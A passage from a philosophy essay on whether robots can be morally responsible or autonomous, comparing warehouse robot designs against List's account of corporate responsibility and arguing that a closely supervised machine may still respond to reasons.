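List's model for a responsible artificial agent is a company. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never found any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks people can hold a company itself responsible if it has procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them, such as an ethics committee whose objections can stop a project. He doesn't infer the company's responsibility from the lack of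 a responsible individual, an inference that would also let us blame a hurricane for the damage it does.

However, a company may have this ability only because the people in it do. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole can respond to moral reasons, by whatever means. That seems fair, but a robot has no members whose judgement it could rely on. The example of companies helps to show that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, but not that engineers can build one entirely from electronics.

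### The three capacities in the warehouse

The table applies the three accounts to the warehouse robots, counting version A's joystick signals as part of its surroundings.

| Version | Does it control its own driving? | Does its own past affect what it does next? | Does it act for reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, telerobot | No, the operator does | Hardly, apart from its momentum | No, though the operator can |
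| B, fixed program | Yes | Yes, for example through its record of where it is going | No |
| C, frozen network | Yes | Yes, but its experience at work never changes its weights | No |
| D, learning at work | Yes, and it changes how it does so | Yes, including the results of earlier trips | No, though it adjusts to delays |

Versions B to D respond to reasons only in the simple sense in which a thermostat responds to cold air by turning on the heating. They go round a box in the aisle, but none of them can weigh the box against anything outside its task, or consider whether to take the trip at all. On List's conditions, version D has some control and some information but no moral judgement, so it isn't responsible for the accident.

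A system can also have one of the three capacities without another. Version D could have a much longer memory and still not respond to moral reasons. A program that only advised the warehouse manager might respond well to reasons about safety but control no machinery.

### Programmers and supervisors

None of these capacities requires a machine to be independent of its programmers. Version B controls its driving with rules they wrote, and the alternating machine scores a full bit even though an engineer designed it to alternate. We could count the engineer's instructions as part of the history of the machine's surroundings, but with a complete history, every deterministic machine would score 0, and so would people if everything they do is determined.

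Acting for reasons doesn't require this independence either. List, like Sullins, compares designers to parents, whose influence doesn't stop their grown daughter from being an agent in her own right. He adds that designers still have duties and that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse them. Ownership is the closest to an exception, because critics who argue from a robot's design say that values from its makers can't be its own. But Battaglia describes ownership as an agent's current understanding and acceptance of the way it acts, which a designed agent could in principle develop.

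Wheeler seems to disagree about supervision, which is a different matter from programming. He says that a self-driving car isn't autonomous if it has to consult a person before it classifies what it sees or acts on it. This is persuasive for a car that can't tell a cyclist from a shadow without help, but less so for one that could drive well by itself if it didn't have to wait for permission. Like the grounded child, that car has the capacity but isn't free to use it.

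Fischer and Ravizza's own example supports this distinction. A learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor lets her, but would have taken over and turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Although the instructor's presence means she could not have made the car go left, she still guides it to the right.

Wheeler reports Dennett's related point that we can sometimes control a thing that controls itself by arranging its surroundings, without undermining its claim to autonomy. If the warehouse manager leaves a pallet in one aisle so that version B will take another, she has decided where version B goes, but it still steers itself. People do the same to one another with road signs and prices.

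A closely supervised machine could therefore have more of the capacity that matters than an unsupervised one. A hospital robot might, for example, need a nurse's approval for every trip. It asks to take a patient her lunch because she hasn't eaten since yesterday. The nurse answers that the patient is having an operation and must not eat. The robot withdraws its request, and the next day it checks the operating list before suggesting any lunches. We would need many more tests to be sure that it was following the reasons and not just the nurse's refusals. If it passed them, it would be responding to reasons in a way that version D can't, even if version D drove around its warehouse unsupervised all night.
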